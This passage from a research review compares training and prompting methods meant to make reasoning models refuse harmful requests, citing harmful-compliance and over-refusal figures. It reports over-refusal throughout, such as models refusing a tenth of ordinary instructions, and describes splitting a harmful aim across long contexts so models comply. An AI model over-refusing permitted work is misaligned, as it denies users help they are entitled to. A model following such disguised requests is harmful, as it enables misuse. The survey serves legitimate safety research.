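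Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, also found that three distilled DeepSeek models were safe with thinking off and much less safe with it on. They based a training method, PreSafe, on this finding. It is meant to get a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to think.

They first record which requests a safe model refuses. This can be the same model with thinking off. They train a small classifier on those decisions and use it to assign every training request a probability of refusal. The reasoning model then gets a temporary extra component that has to predict this probability from the activations for the request alone. Training minimises

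$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

where the first term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to think about harmless ones, and the second measures the error in the predicted probabilities. The second term forces the model to represent the decision before its first thinking token. The researchers remove the extra component after training.

Across six models, PreSafe cut harmful compliance from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1% on StrongREJECT, and from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% on WildJailbreak. Scores on mathematics and science questions barely changed in the two models tested. The researchers also trained a version of the 7B DeepSeek model without the second term. Learning to refuse at once was nearly enough for the plain requests in StrongREJECT, where compliance was 11.2% without the second term and 5.4% with it. The disguised requests in WildJailbreak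 needed the early decision as well, with compliance at 53.6% without the second term and 18.8% with it.

PreSafe's effect on harmless requests is less clear. The researchers tested it on 500 ordinary instructions rather than on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The trained models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of them, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% before training. Refusing one ordinary instruction in ten is a lot, and the rate on borderline requests could be much higher. Still, these results suggest that a model can refuse reliably without deliberating in text if it makes a good decision early.

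### Methods meant to produce deliberation

Other methods are meant to make the thought itself more careful. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them. Three add safety text while the model is thinking. SafePath starts the thought with a short reminder, PSR repeatedly prompts the model to judge whether what it has written is harmful, and SafeRemind adds a reminder when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words. The other six change the model through training. The table gives results for five of the nine on two models.

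| Method | Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful compliance | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

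None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both error rates. STAR-1, which trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules, made Qwen much more cautious and GPT-OSS much less cautious.

Ri and colleagues describe these changes as movement along a trade-off, which may be too harsh on some methods. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen's harmful compliance by 56.0 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 38.6, so the average of the two error rates fell from 46% to 38%. This change could come from a more cautious threshold alone or from better judgement combined with more caution. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the methods at the same over-refusal rate.

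The three methods that add text during thinking nearly always made models reverse their decisions less often. In Phi, reversals that affected the outcome fell by 64% to 93%. This suggests that a reminder at the start mostly gives the model more cautious text to continue. But this evidence is only indirect, because a safer model might also reverse its decision less often by starting with the right one.

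### Conflicting results for ThinkSafe

ThinkSafe looks much better in its developers' own tests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, argue that many reasoning models can still recognise harm but have become less likely to act on it. They tell a model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect the thoughts and refusals it writes. A separate classifier removes unsafe responses. They then train the model on the remaining responses without the added instruction, along with its own answers to harmless requests.

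In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 38.35% to 7.35%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. With the same model and method, Ri and colleagues found that over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%, but they used much harder harmless requests. Without any added defence, GPT-OSS refused 7.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 58.1% of those in OR-Bench, one of Ri and colleagues' main test sets. The training also differed. Ri and colleagues made one pass through the data with a penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas Lee and colleagues made three passes without that penalty in their main version.

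Harder questions can't explain every disagreement of this kind. For the 7B DeepSeek model, Lee and colleagues report over-refusal on XSTest of 2.4% after STAR-1 training and 0.0% after SafePath training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.4% after STAR-1 and 41.2% after SafePath for the same model and benchmark. The training runs or the scoring must have differed. Until someone reconciles these figures, a low over-refusal rate from a single paper is weak evidence that a method improves judgement.

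To test whether the reasoning in the training examples matters, Lee and colleagues also removed the thoughts from the refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless requests. The average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in the 7B DeepSeek model and from 19.1% to 33.7% in the 8B one, but fell from 29.6% to 27.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. The two DeepSeek models therefore did better when trained on refusals with reasoning. This seems to conflict with PreSafe's success with immediate refusals, but the two projects used different data, and PreSafe added a separate signal for the early decision. Lee and colleagues also suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may have disrupted the models.

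### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Thinking is most likely to help when the request doesn't state what the user wants, because the model must work out the user's aim before it can recognise that the aim is harmful. Similarly, o1 had to decode a message before it could refuse.

Fu and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests and 15 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one condition, the harmful request appeared in full somewhere in the prompt. In the others, the model had to combine separate pieces of information to work out the same aim. The final question was neutral in every case. A response counted as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful aim.

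| Length of the surrounding text | Safe responses, aim stated | Safe responses, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

When three models from 2025 had to infer the aim in the longest texts, the share of safe responses was 75% to 82% for GPT-5.2, 42% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 11% to 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. Difficulty in putting the pieces together doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-OSS-20B worked out harmless aims built in the same way at least 95% of the time.

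More thinking led to more safe responses. In texts of 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely in 12% of cases with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. The researchers also examined the thoughts of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in texts of 16,000 tokens. It failed to recognise the combined aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases with low effort, but in only 13.0% with high effort. The share of cases in which it gave a warning but still complied fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

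This is the best evidence that the length of a thought can change whether a model refuses. It suggests that this happens because extra thinking gives the model information it didn't have at the start. In the experiments by Ri and colleagues, the model had the whole request from the beginning, so there was usually less to discover.

However, Fu and colleagues didn't report over-refusal at each level of effort. In the tests by Ri and colleagues, GPT-OSS was also the model that refused more requests of every kind with thinking on. Some of the gain could therefore come from greater caution. The fall in unrecognised harm suggests that better understanding contributed too, but the researchers point out that the thoughts alone can't prove this.

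### Larger and closed models

Most of this evidence comes from open models of moderate size. Ri and colleagues' four main models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used models no larger than that. Researchers need access to a model's activations to train a probe, and they need to edit the thought to see what it causes. Developers of the most capable models usually allow neither. Both groups tested single requests, not long conversations.

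*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), one of the few comparisons to include closed models, tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed the rate at which each model declined in its own voice by at most 1.5 percentage points. It had a bigger effect on how Qwen3-32B refused. Refusals without explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and those giving an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%, though the other models didn't all follow this pattern.

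This suggests that the small net effect of thinking isn't confined to small open models. It doesn't show that reasoning left each decision unchanged, because many changes could cancel out and barely move the overall rate. All of the comparisons also predate the current generation of models, and developers may since have trained models to use their reasoning differently.

### Thinking before a restricted answer

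Few experiments directly examine what happens when a model thinks freely and then has to answer in a fixed format. *When Choices Become Risks* reports one, which compared Qwen3-8B with and without thinking and got mixed results on multiple-choice questions.

Tool calls are a related case, because a call has a fixed form even when the thought before it doesn't. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe could predict with high confidence whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any tokens. When they changed the activations along the direction that tracked this decision, the model's behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. In its thinking, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. These decisions were about using a tool,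 not refusing a harmful request, but the early prediction closely resembles what Ri and colleagues found.

If refusal works the same way, adding a thought before a one-letter answer could have two different effects. A model that leans towards refusal but can't express it in one letter might write the refusal in the thought, and that text could then influence the letter. The thought would help even without real deliberation. But if the demand for a letter has already weakened the leaning towards refusal, as the activations that Epifantsev and colleagues measured suggest, the model may begin its thought less inclined to refuse and simply compare the options.

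Researchers could test whether the short format changes the model's thinking or the step from thought to answer. They would take the thought a model wrote for an open-ended harmful question and insert it before the model answers a multiple-choice version of the same question, with "refuse" as one of the options. If the model chose "refuse" much more often than after its own multiple-choice thought, the format must have changed the thinking. If it still chose another option after a thought that concluded it should refuse, the problem would lie in the step from thought to answer. Running the same test on harmless questions would show whether the model had become better at judging what to refuse or was only refusing more often.
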